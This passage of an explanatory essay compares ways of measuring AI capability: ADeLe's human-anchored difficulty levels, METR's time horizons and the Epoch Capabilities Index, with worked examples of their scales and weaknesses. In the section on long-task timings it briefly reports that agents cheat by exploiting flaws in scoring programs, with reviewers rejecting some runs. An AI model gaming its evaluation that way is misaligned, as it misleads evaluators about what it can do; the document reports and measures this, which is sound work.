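| PISA, the OECD's school test | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS, a mathematics and science test | Pupils in grades 4 and 8, from 30 countries | 300 |
| ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests | Mainly two large groups, with average ages of 25 and 26 | 25 |
| UK Biobank, a health study | 168,415 people from a group aged 40 to 69 | 13 |
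| ReliabilityBench, a test built for AI | 189 residents of the US and the UK | 401 |

None of these samples is representative of the world's population, so the team used language models to adjust the results. Each prompt included the question, a description of the test-takers and the share who had answered correctly. The team asked the models to estimate what share of the world's population would answer correctly, allowing for schooling, forgetting, age, health and language.

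One PISA question gives the formula *n*/P = 140, where *n* is the number of steps a man takes per minute and P is the length of his pace in metres. It asks pupils to calculate how fast Bernard walks if his pace is 0.80 metres. He takes 112 steps a minute, so he covers 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. Only 19% of pupils got this right, which would put the question at level 0.7 if they represented the world's population. If a language model estimated that 5% of the world's population could answer it, the question would move to level 1.3.

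### How good are the estimates?

Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues tested the method on a smaller problem. They gave five language models the results of a subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked them to estimate the success rate of everyone who took the test. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, 9 to 11 on PISA, and 12 to 16 on TIMSS.

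The paper compares these errors with those of a simpler method, which uses the subgroup's own success rate as the estimate. On ICAR, this method was off by 6.8 points, so the language models roughly halved the error. On TIMSS, it was off by 12.9 points. Two of the five models did slightly better and three did worse. All five were also worse at ranking the questions by difficulty. Their estimates had correlations of 0.53 to 0.71 with the true rates, compared with 0.83 for the subgroup's rates.

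Estimating results for the whole world requires much more extrapolation, and here the models' estimates differed widely. On 57 TIMSS items, DeepSeek's estimates for the world differed from the pupils' actual results by 9 points on average, while those of the other four models differed by 43 to 45 points. Some difference is expected because the pupils don't represent the world's population, but the five models' estimates can't all be close to the truth about the same population.

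An error of a given number of percentage points also changes the level more when fewer people can solve the item, because the scale is logarithmic. If 50% of people can solve an item and the estimate is 53%, its level changes from 0.30 to 0.28. If one person in 1,000 can solve it and the estimate is three percentage points too high, the level drops from 3 to 1.5. The accuracy of the estimates on ICAR is therefore weak evidence of their accuracy for the rare successes that would define the upper levels.

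### Who counts as human

Romero and colleagues point out that much research on people relies on samples from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. The choice of sample can decide whether a system counts as human-level. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four options each, experts average about 70%. Most of the world's population would do little better than the 25% expected from guessing. A system that scores 60% is therefore below human level when compared with experts, but far above it when compared with the world's population.

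Using the world's population as the reference creates its own bias. That population includes babies and people with dementia, which makes "human level" easier to reach than it would be with a sample of healthy, educated adults. The largest countries also dominate the average.

Language models may add another bias. Romero and colleagues sorted the TIMSS countries into two groups by how well the models had done. The correlation was about 0.59 in the first group, which was mostly Western and English-speaking countries, including the US, England and Australia. It was 0.02 in the second, which included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. They present this as evidence that the method fails predictably, with cultural distance, though Finland doesn't fit that explanation well. Even if the explanation is right, most people live outside the countries where the method works, which is a serious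 problem for a scale meant to represent the world.

Romero and colleagues answer the charge of circularity with an analogy to length. People could use the average human foot as a unit to measure feet and everything else, and it would hardly matter whose feet they had started with. This works for length because changing the foot multiplies every measurement by the same number, so the order of lengths stays the same. But changing the population can change which of two questions is harder. A question about a topic that schools teach early in one country and late in another may be easier than a second question in the first country and harder in the other.

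### Is it a ratio scale?

Both teams describe ADeLe's levels as a ratio scale, on which an item at level 6 is twice as demanding as one at level 3. Romero and colleagues partly tested this. For each scale, they took the items whose highest demand was on that scale, averaged their estimated difficulty for humanity at each level, and fitted a straight line. If the original rule held, the share of people who succeed would fall by a factor of 10 with each added level on every scale.

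| Scale | Fitted base | Fall in the share who succeed, from level 1 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | About 1,000,000 times |
| Attention | 17 | 87,000 times |
| *Original assumption* | *10* | *10,000 times* |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 2,000 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 670 times |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 9 times |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 7 times |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 2.5 times |

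These bases are rough, since each line is fitted to five points at most. But they differ so much that equal levels on two scales clearly don't mean equal rarity. Romero and colleagues consider the knowledge scale well calibrated, although its base gives a fall over four levels that is 15 times smaller than under the original rule. For mind modelling, the line slopes the wrong way, implying that more people would succeed on higher-level items. The paper attributes this to a shortage of examples at levels 3 and 4.

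A base near 1 means that the levels barely track human difficulty, and it magnifies every error in the estimates. If a language model's estimate for an item changed from 50% of humanity to 40%, the item would move by a tenth of a level with base 10, but by almost half a level with the base for comprehension. The proposed remedy is to move some of the levels down and write harder items for the top.

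The data may be partly responsible, because many of the questions were multiple-choice. If people who don't know the answer guess, about a quarter of them will get a four-option question right, however hard it is. With base 10, such a question can't get above level 0.6.

The zero point is also uncertain. In the rubrics, level 0 means that an item makes no demand on an ability, while in the formula it means that everyone succeeds. If the two meanings agreed, the fitted lines would give a share of 100% at level 0. Instead, the line for spatial reasoning gives between 1% and 4%, depending on the version of the formula, and the line for volume gives an impossible share of more than 350%. No item could have tested this directly, because an item whose highest demand is 0 would make no demands at all.

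The formula has two versions because Romero and colleagues describe the original ADeLe scale by L = log_B(√B/*p*), which always gives a level half a step higher than the new formula, −log_B(*p*). Under the original formula, one person in 316 can solve an item at level 3, compared with one in 1,000 under the new formula and one in 100 under the rule of thumb in *Nature*. The original scale starts at 0.5, the level of an item that everyone can solve.

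Zhou and colleagues say that "twice as demanding" means the log-odds of success halve when the level doubles. This conflicts with the logistic curve in their own method, on which the log-odds fall by the same amount with each level and reach zero at the model's ability. For a model with an ability of 4 and a slope of 1, the log-odds are 3 at level 1, 2 at level 2 and 0 at level 4. If they halved with each doubling, they would be 3, 1.5 and 0.75, and would never reach zero. No level would then give the model an even chance of success, so it would have no ability in ADeLe's sense.

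The new formula by itself yields a ratio scale, but the scale measures rarity. Suppose one person in 100 can solve each of two items, and success on one doesn't affect the chance of success on the other. Then one person in 10,000 can solve both, and the levels add up: 2 + 2 = 4. Twice the level therefore has a clear meaning, and changing the base of the logarithm only changes the unit.

However, rarity is not proportional to ability. If ability in the population follows a bell curve, a person who is one in 1,000 (level 3) is 3.1 standard deviations above the average, and a person who is one in a million (level 6) is 4.8 above it. Doubling the level from 3 to 6 therefore increases the distance from the average by only about half.

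### Where the human anchor runs out

The rarest possible success is one person out of the roughly eight billion alive. That is level 9.9 with base 10 and level 6.6 with base 32. With the base fitted for comprehension, it would be level 48, which shows that the levels on that scale have little to do with how hard tasks are for people.

Human test results firmly support only the bottom of the scale. Everything from about level 5 upwards is an extrapolation from easier items or a language model's guess. To have a 95% chance of finding even one person who can solve an item at level 5, researchers would have to test about 300,000 people, and at level 7 about 30 million. The UK Biobank sample of 168,415 is among the largest in the collection, and its 13 questions were easy enough for many people to answer.

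ADeLe's own test ceiling is in the same region. GPT-4o rated no item above level 5, so all harder items share that label. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* describes the label as covering demands beyond the rubric's highest example. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have very few good items of this kind.

Some of the 15 models nevertheless have abilities above 5, because they solved many items at level 5 and the fitted curve crosses 50% only at a higher level. The curve's shape there depends on the team's assumption of zero success at level 20, which they added as an artificial data point with half of the total weight in the fit. Estimates for stronger models would depend even more on this choice.

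Levels above 9.9 could still mean something. We could imagine a larger population with the same distribution of ability, so that level 12 is what one person in a trillion could do. But this requires knowing the shape of the distribution far beyond the ability of anyone who has ever lived. We could also count attempts instead of people. If everyone alive tried an item 125 times and only one attempt succeeded, the chance of success per attempt would be one in a trillion, which is again level 12. This suits problems that people can solve by lucky guesses, and it comes close to measuring difficulty by the amount of search a problem requires.

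Zhou and colleagues plan to add levels above 5 without changing the existing ones. This is easy for volume, since the next level would start at 10,000 minutes, or about four working weeks. For logical reasoning, someone would have to describe a level 8 and find items for it, and the authors would have to rely on their own sense of difficulty to decide how far it was from level 7.

Some tasks have no level on a human scale. Nobody can multiply two 1,000-digit numbers in one second without a machine, and a larger population or more attempts would make no practical difference. The formula gives this task an effectively infinite level, yet any cheap computer can do it.

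## Human working time as the unit: METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it, whereas ADeLe rates a task by how many people could do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model has a 50% chance of succeeding. The unit is familiar and puts a three-second question and an eight-hour project on the same scale.

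A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the model works on it. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### How METR calculates a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These five give an idea of the range:

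| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster |

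To time the tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years of experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no usable timings and estimated the length themselves.

AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure, and where a task yields a score, human performance sets the pass mark. Finally, the team fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results:

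P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's horizon, and the slope β is how much the agent's log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. Item response theory uses the same curve, but here a task's difficulty is measured by how long it takes humans instead of being estimated from other AI models' answers, so a task's place on the scale doesn't change when new models are added.

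Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6 (an invented figure). A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the chance of success is 23%.

| Human time for the task | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 1.4 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 0.6 | 65% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 4 hours | −1.2 | 23% |
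| 8 hours | −1.8 | 14% |

The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From two seconds to a work week

In the first study, the horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (OpenAI, 2025). The horizon of the leading models doubled every 207 days over that period, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In the table, GPT-2's result comes from the first suite, GPT-6 Astra's from a third suite that METR introduced in November 2026, and the rest from the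 second.

| Model | Year | 50% horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4, first version | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a work week | |

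The range for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model solved most of the suite. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the benchmark was nearly saturated and that the 12-hour figure shouldn't be taken literally. If a government had capped time horizons at 24 hours, METR's result could not have shown whether Opus 4.6 was legal.

In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page with the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer tasks and noted that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months, but that most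 of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

If that pace continues, the horizon will grow from a 40-hour working week to a 167-hour working month in a little over seven months, by mid-2027. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate, based on the slower trend since 2019, was mid-2029, but they noted that the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 implied 2027.

### Twice the horizon and twice the ability

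Minutes form a ratio scale for task length, but a model with a four-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as able as one with a two-hour horizon. Lewis points out that if ability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which added 6.7 hours, would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it, which had brought the horizon from nothing to 5.3 hours. Measured in doublings, the same step is only 1.2, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

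METR's formula gives a reason to measure progress in doublings of the time horizon. For models with the same slope, each doubling adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every task. Exponential growth in hours is then steady growth in log-odds, so the steep upward curve on METR's well-known chart doesn't show that ability is accelerating. A shrinking doubling time would show it, provided that doublings are equal steps in ability.

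Doublings of the time horizon are equal steps in capability only if a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount whenever its human time doubles. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming in advance how human time relates to difficulty for AI. At most task lengths, difficulty rose fairly evenly with each doubling, but it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

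The leading models crossed that easy stretch between 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reached an hour. So some of the rapid growth in those years may be due to the scale rather than to better models. That stretch can't explain the growth in 2026, which began from a horizon of several hours.

### Whose hours, on which tasks?

The choice of task suite affects the trend. When METR switched to its second suite, the horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 2.3 to 3.6 hours. GPT-5's horizon went from 16 to 59 times as long as GPT-4's, although neither model had changed. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks and that it added tasks without a strict selection rule, but it considers the new suite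 better overall.

Most of the tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, because METR needs self-contained problems that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as novelty and a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model's measured horizon applies only to a particular kind of work.

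The November update included a few tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, an improvement on a year earlier, when every model was "clearly below the bar". These ratings are ordinal, so nobody can convert them into hours or a doubling time.

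Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between METR's tasks and real work is enormous. In internal company data, the horizon at an 80% success rate is about 9 minutes on Google staff's work and 16 minutes on OpenAI staff's work. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam obtained those estimates by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so an error in the conversion would change the ratios. Naam also lists the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. Even so, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on work from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

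Part of that gap may arise because a task's length depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues tested models on a few real software repairs from METR's own projects. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times much better. A repair could be a 20-minute task for a maintainer and a three-hour task for a contractor. METR replies that readers should think of its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. That clarifies the unit, but employers who want to know whether AI can replace their experienced staff need a different unit.

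The human timings are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler's post on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), recalculates the horizons. METR averages only successful attempts, but the people who failed would presumably have needed longer, and allowing for them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times were wrong by as much as two people's times usually differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

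If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, but the ratios between models stay the same, and so does the trend. Errors that depend on a task's length are more harmful because they can change those ratios. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They think the SWE-bench annotators underestimated how long the easiest repairs take, which made the weaker models' horizons look too short and progress look too fast. ErnestScribbler raises a similar possibility, that METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which the available data can't confirm or rule out.

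Such errors are most likely on long tasks. METR's second suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them, relying on estimates for the other 26. Agents also cheat on long tasks, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of runs initially scored as successes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR checks suspicious runs and re-scores them before it publishes a horizon, so cheating distorts the published figure only to the extent that reviewers miss it.

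### Why 50%?

A model that fails half the time is of little use for many jobs. Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons at 80% success, which were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. The invented model above fits this pattern, with a horizon of an hour at 50% and 12 minutes at 80%. At 99%, its horizon would be only 18 seconds.

The choice of success rate can also change which model is ahead, because METR fits a separate slope for each model. Suppose a second model has a 50% horizon of 50 minutes and a slope of 1. Its success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer, but it is more reliable than the first model on short tasks. Its 80% horizon is 19 minutes, which puts it ahead of the first model at 80%, although it is behind at 50%.

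According to METR, the trend hardly depends on which success rate is chosen. In the first study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects a similar trend at higher success rates, but this is an extrapolation, and people who need 99% reliability care about the length of the horizon at least as much as how fast it grows.

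How much the horizon shrinks at higher success rates also depends on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores the idea that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The success rate of a model with a one-hour horizon would then halve with each additional hour of task length. Its 80% horizon would be 19 minutes and its 99% horizon 52 seconds, both longer than on the logistic curve. But it would do worse on long tasks, succeeding on 6% of four-hour tasks compared with 23% on the logistic curve.

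### Is a longer task a harder task?

METR's case for using time is partly empirical. In the first study, a straight line relating the average success rate of all models to the logarithm of the time humans take explained 83% of the variation. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) offers a plausible reason, which is that agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. A sample of failures supports this. In 12 of 31 failed runs, an early GPT-4 model kept repeating an action that hadn't worked, while o1, a later OpenAI model, did so in 2 of 32.

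Human working time is still an imperfect measure of difficulty. Some spatial reasoning and everyday physics problems that people solve at a glance have been hard for AI, while AI quickly does some work that would take people extremely long. The half-life paper notes that human time therefore can't account for every improvement in AI. If a model learned to solve a visual puzzle that takes people five seconds but was previously impossible for AI, its time horizon wouldn't necessarily increase.

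METR does not measure a task's length by adding up work that people could do in parallel. It counts solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. The same rule applies to multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by hand. This takes about a million single-digit multiplications, or some 1,400 hours at five seconds each, but people could share most of the work. Without the rule, a pocket calculator program would have a time horizon of eight working months.

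Under the rule, the horizon measures work in which later steps depend on earlier ones, such as debugging a system where each repair reveals another fault. This is more precise than "difficulty", but it requires a judgement about how far a job can be divided, since most large projects can be divided to some extent.

### Beyond what people can do

Timing people on tasks becomes expensive long before AI surpasses them. On the longer tasks in the first study, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. If METR wanted three successful timings for each of 30 month-long tasks, it would have to pay for about 30,000 hours of expert work, twelve times as much as for the entire first study. This estimate assumes the same failure rate and that failed attempts take as long as successful ones.

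More money wouldn't remove the delay in measuring long tasks. Someone has to work for a year to show that a task takes a year, and if the horizon continued to double every 3.6 months, it would grow tenfold during that year. By the time the result came in, the task might be too easy to distinguish the best models from one another.

METR uses estimated times as its substitute. Estimates take little effort to produce, and they let METR include tasks that nobody has time to finish. But if people overestimate week-long tasks by a factor of two, a reported horizon of 40 hours is really 20 hours, a difference equal to 3.6 months of progress at the current rate. Researchers can test for this error only by timing some of the tasks, and they have the fewest timings for the longest tasks, where they need them most.

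Evaluators could also count the working time of teams. Ten people working for three years would make a task of 30 person-years. This would extend the scale well beyond what one person could finish, but person-years don't measure the same thing as a single person's hours. Thirty people can't necessarily do in one year what ten do in three, and METR's rule against divisible work would exclude some of the effort in the total. Evaluators would need a second number for how much of the project has to happen in sequence.

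Neither substitute works for a task that no person or team can do. The human time for such a task is undefined, not just very long, so the task can't be placed on the horizontal axis of METR's curve, and solving it couldn't raise a model's horizon.

If a model succeeds more than half the time on tasks of every length that people can do, its fitted curve never falls to 50%, and it has no finite horizon. Kwa and colleagues note that a future artificial general intelligence "could technically have an infinite time horizon". This would not be a maximum of capability, because one model might only match a competent professional on every project while another did the same projects far better and in a thousandth of the time, and both would have an infinite horizon. METR also set the pass marks for seven research tasks of eight hours each at the average score of people who had worked for seven to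 nine hours, so a model gains nothing by exceeding that score.

A finite horizon doesn't prove that a model is worse than people. METR's human participants failed on nearly half of the longer attempts, so they might well have a finite horizon too if METR fitted the same curve to them. The hours measure how long a task takes people who succeed, without accounting for how often people would succeed.

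Evaluators can do without human times by measuring what models contribute to actual work, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did for AI research. A speed-up is meaningful even when no person could do some of the work, but it depends on the organisation as well as the model. The same model may speed up one laboratory less than another because that laboratory spends more of its time waiting for experiments to finish.

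## One index from many tests: the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines existing benchmark scores. Epoch AI developed the method in 2025 with researchers from Google DeepMind, which funded the work. It requires no new human test-takers, whereas METR had to pay people for thousands of hours of work to measure time horizons.

Most models have taken only a minority of the benchmarks. The first dataset covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but contained only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A simple average would favour models that had mostly taken easy benchmarks. Epoch AI instead assumes that each model has one ability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α:

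expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the logistic curve of item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single items. The slope determines how fast the score changes around 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. WeirdML therefore separates models less sharply, but over a wider range.

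### Three models, two tests

Suppose model A has taken only test 1, model C has taken only test 2, and model B has taken both.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | |
| B | 73% | 27% |
| C | | 73% |

A score of 27% corresponds to log-odds of −1, and a score of 73% to log-odds of 1. If both tests have a slope of 1 and the difficulty of test 1 is set at zero, A's ability is −1 and B's is 1. B scored 27% on test 2, so that test's difficulty is one unit above B's ability, at 2. C scored 73% on test 2, so C's ability is one unit above that difficulty, at 3. C is therefore four units ahead of A, although they have no test in common. A's expected score on test 2 is 5%, and C's expected score on test 1 is 95%.

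However, these four scores don't show that the slopes are equal. If test 2 has a slope of 0.5, its difficulty becomes 3 and C's ability becomes 5, and all four scores still fit exactly. C's lead over B doubles from two units to four. If the models came out a year apart, progress was steady if the slope is 1, but its pace doubled if the slope is 0.5. To find out which slope is right, someone would have to give A test 2 as well. A should score 5% if the slope is 1 and 12% if it is 0.5.

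Epoch AI fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for values that closely predict every score in the dataset. A single ability value has to account for all of a model's scores, which can differ widely. For example, Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini at about 142 points, with 78% on a mock version of a US school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath.

### The zero, the unit and the top scores

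The zero is arbitrary, as on any logistic scale. The unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. In the 2025 paper, Epoch AI gave WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5's ability at 2.65. The published index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

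Multiplying the paper's abilities by 24 and adding 87 roughly reproduces the published scores, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. GPT-5's score is 1.7 times GPT-4's on the paper's scale but 1.2 times GPT-4's on the published one, so neither ratio is meaningful. Epoch AI agrees that the numbers are not meaningful by themselves but calls the scale linear, so in theory a ten-point gain should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it.

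In June 2026, the index ranked 198 models, according to ProPakistani, a news site. Lewis says it uses about 50 benchmarks. The table shows some of the models that set new records. All but the last score come from an analysis with data up to December 2025, and later updates have shifted some of them slightly.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 |
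| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161 |

GPT-5.5 Pro scored one point below Fable 5. According to the online profile *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index are not directly comparable with these, because that version relies mostly on internal benchmarks.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* examines the 17 models that set records between December 2021 and December 2025. Two straight lines that meet in April 2024 fit their scores better than a single line. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that month and by 15.5 points a year after it. The 90% interval for the ratio between the two rates is 1.3 to 3.1, and the change could have come between March 2023 and August 2024. Epoch AI more recently estimated a rate of 14 points a year since September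 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate for other models is 6 points a year.

The apparent acceleration could be a false alarm. When Epoch AI tried a similar method on simulated data with steady progress, the method wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The 2024 analysis has better support, because two lines fit better than one in about 90% of resampled datasets, even with a penalty for the extra complexity. But Epoch AI didn't compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve, in which progress accelerates throughout.

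The finding also depends on the assumed curve. For the same three models, with both slopes at 1, replacing every ability and difficulty *x* with e^*x* changes the tests' difficulties from 0 and 2 to 1 and 7.4.

| Scale | A | B | C | Gain from A to B | Gain from B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Transformed | 0.37 | 2.7 | 20 | 2.4 | 17 |

The transformed scale needs a different curve, where the expected score is ability / (ability + difficulty). B's expected score on test 2 is 2.7 / (2.7 + 7.4), or 27%, as before. Both versions predict the same score for every model on every test, so no test result could favour one of them. Yet progress is steady on the original scale, while on the transformed scale it is seven times as fast in the second year as in the first.

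The same works for any transformation that keeps the order of the abilities, as long as the curve is changed to match. METR's time horizon is nearly a real example of such a transformation. Epoch AI found that the horizon grows roughly exponentially with ability on the index, and at launch about five points corresponded to one doubling. Steady growth in ECI therefore looks exponential when measured in hours of time horizon. Lewis considers the ECI and time horizon charts essentially the same, with a transformed vertical axis.

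A transformation can also remove the speed-up. The record was about 127 in April 2024. If every point above 127 counted as 0.54 points, the record would have risen by 8.3 points a year throughout. Every benchmark's curve would then have to become almost twice as steep above 127, which is contrived. The logistic curve is simpler, which is a reason to prefer it as a convention but doesn't show that equal steps on the index are equal amounts of capability.

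Epoch AI also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It fitted the scores equally well, explaining 87% of the variation compared with 86% for the logistic curve, so the data don't single out the logistic curve. The choice affects the ability scale: going from 50% to 73% takes the same increase in ability as going from 73% to 88% on the logistic curve, but about one and a half times as much on the straight line.

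People's impressions don't settle the matter either. On an early version of the index, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 was perhaps double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, although the later jump had impressed many people less. Epoch AI suggested that the estimates for the older models were unreliable because those models had few scores. Lewis replies that the intervals come from the model's assumptions and needn't match anyone's sense of how impressive a model is.

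Lewis thinks the choice of curve matters less than changes in the benchmarks. Many benchmarks from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. This may have skewed the index towards those skills. Lewis found that the slopes of these benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. If the real difference is larger, the index overstates recent progress, just as too shallow a slope for test 2 overstated C's lead over B.

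METR's data also show a speed-up in 2024, but Lewis suspects a similar cause. The models were then moving from METR's very short tasks to its longer ones, which may separate models more sharply. WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, shows no acceleration. Lewis admits this is far from conclusive, since the newer benchmarks may really separate models more sharply and the index may account for that correctly.

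The order in which models rank would stay the same under any change of scale. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year from March 2023, while ten models broke it in the 20 months after April 2024. But this count depends on how often companies release models, since a company could set ten records by releasing one improvement in ten small steps. So there was probably a speed-up on the logistic scale, but "nearly twice as fast" describes progress on that scale and a particular set of benchmarks.

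### When nearly every benchmark is solved

The index's formula has no maximum, as Epoch AI notes, because more ability always raises the expected score a little. The benchmarks still impose a test ceiling. Suppose a benchmark has 200 items and the same slope as ARC-AGI. Around the middle, going from 100 correct answers to 102 corresponds to a gain of 0.2 ECI points. Near the top, going from 194 to 196 corresponds to a gain of 2 points, ten times as much, and those two items may be the ones with mistakes in the answer key.

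Such mistakes can be common. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that correcting that benchmark raised the models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same. The errors would therefore have had little effect on an index based only on the models' order, but they matter more for one that interprets the size of each gap, especially near the top. Epoch AI can set a benchmark's maximum below 100% to allow for faulty items, but it has to know how many there are.

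Nearly solved benchmarks have little influence on the index as long as other benchmarks are still hard. Under the noise formula in Epoch AI's current method, a score of 97.5% makes the estimate of a model's ability about three times as uncertain as a score of 50% on the same benchmark. If all the scores are that high, however, the index has to be calculated from these less informative results.

The uncertainty is already lopsided for strong models. Epoch AI put Claude Opus 4.7 at 156.3, with an interval from 153.5 to 163.9. The interval extends 2.8 points below the estimate and 7.6 above it, as one would expect when high scores rule out low abilities but hardly limit how high the ability could be. With intervals this wide, Fable 5's one-point lead over GPT-5.5 Pro is weak evidence that it is the better model.

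Epoch AI's inclusion rules also limit the index. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. If a new model scored above 90% on almost every test, it would get no ECI, even though it might be far ahead of every model on the list.

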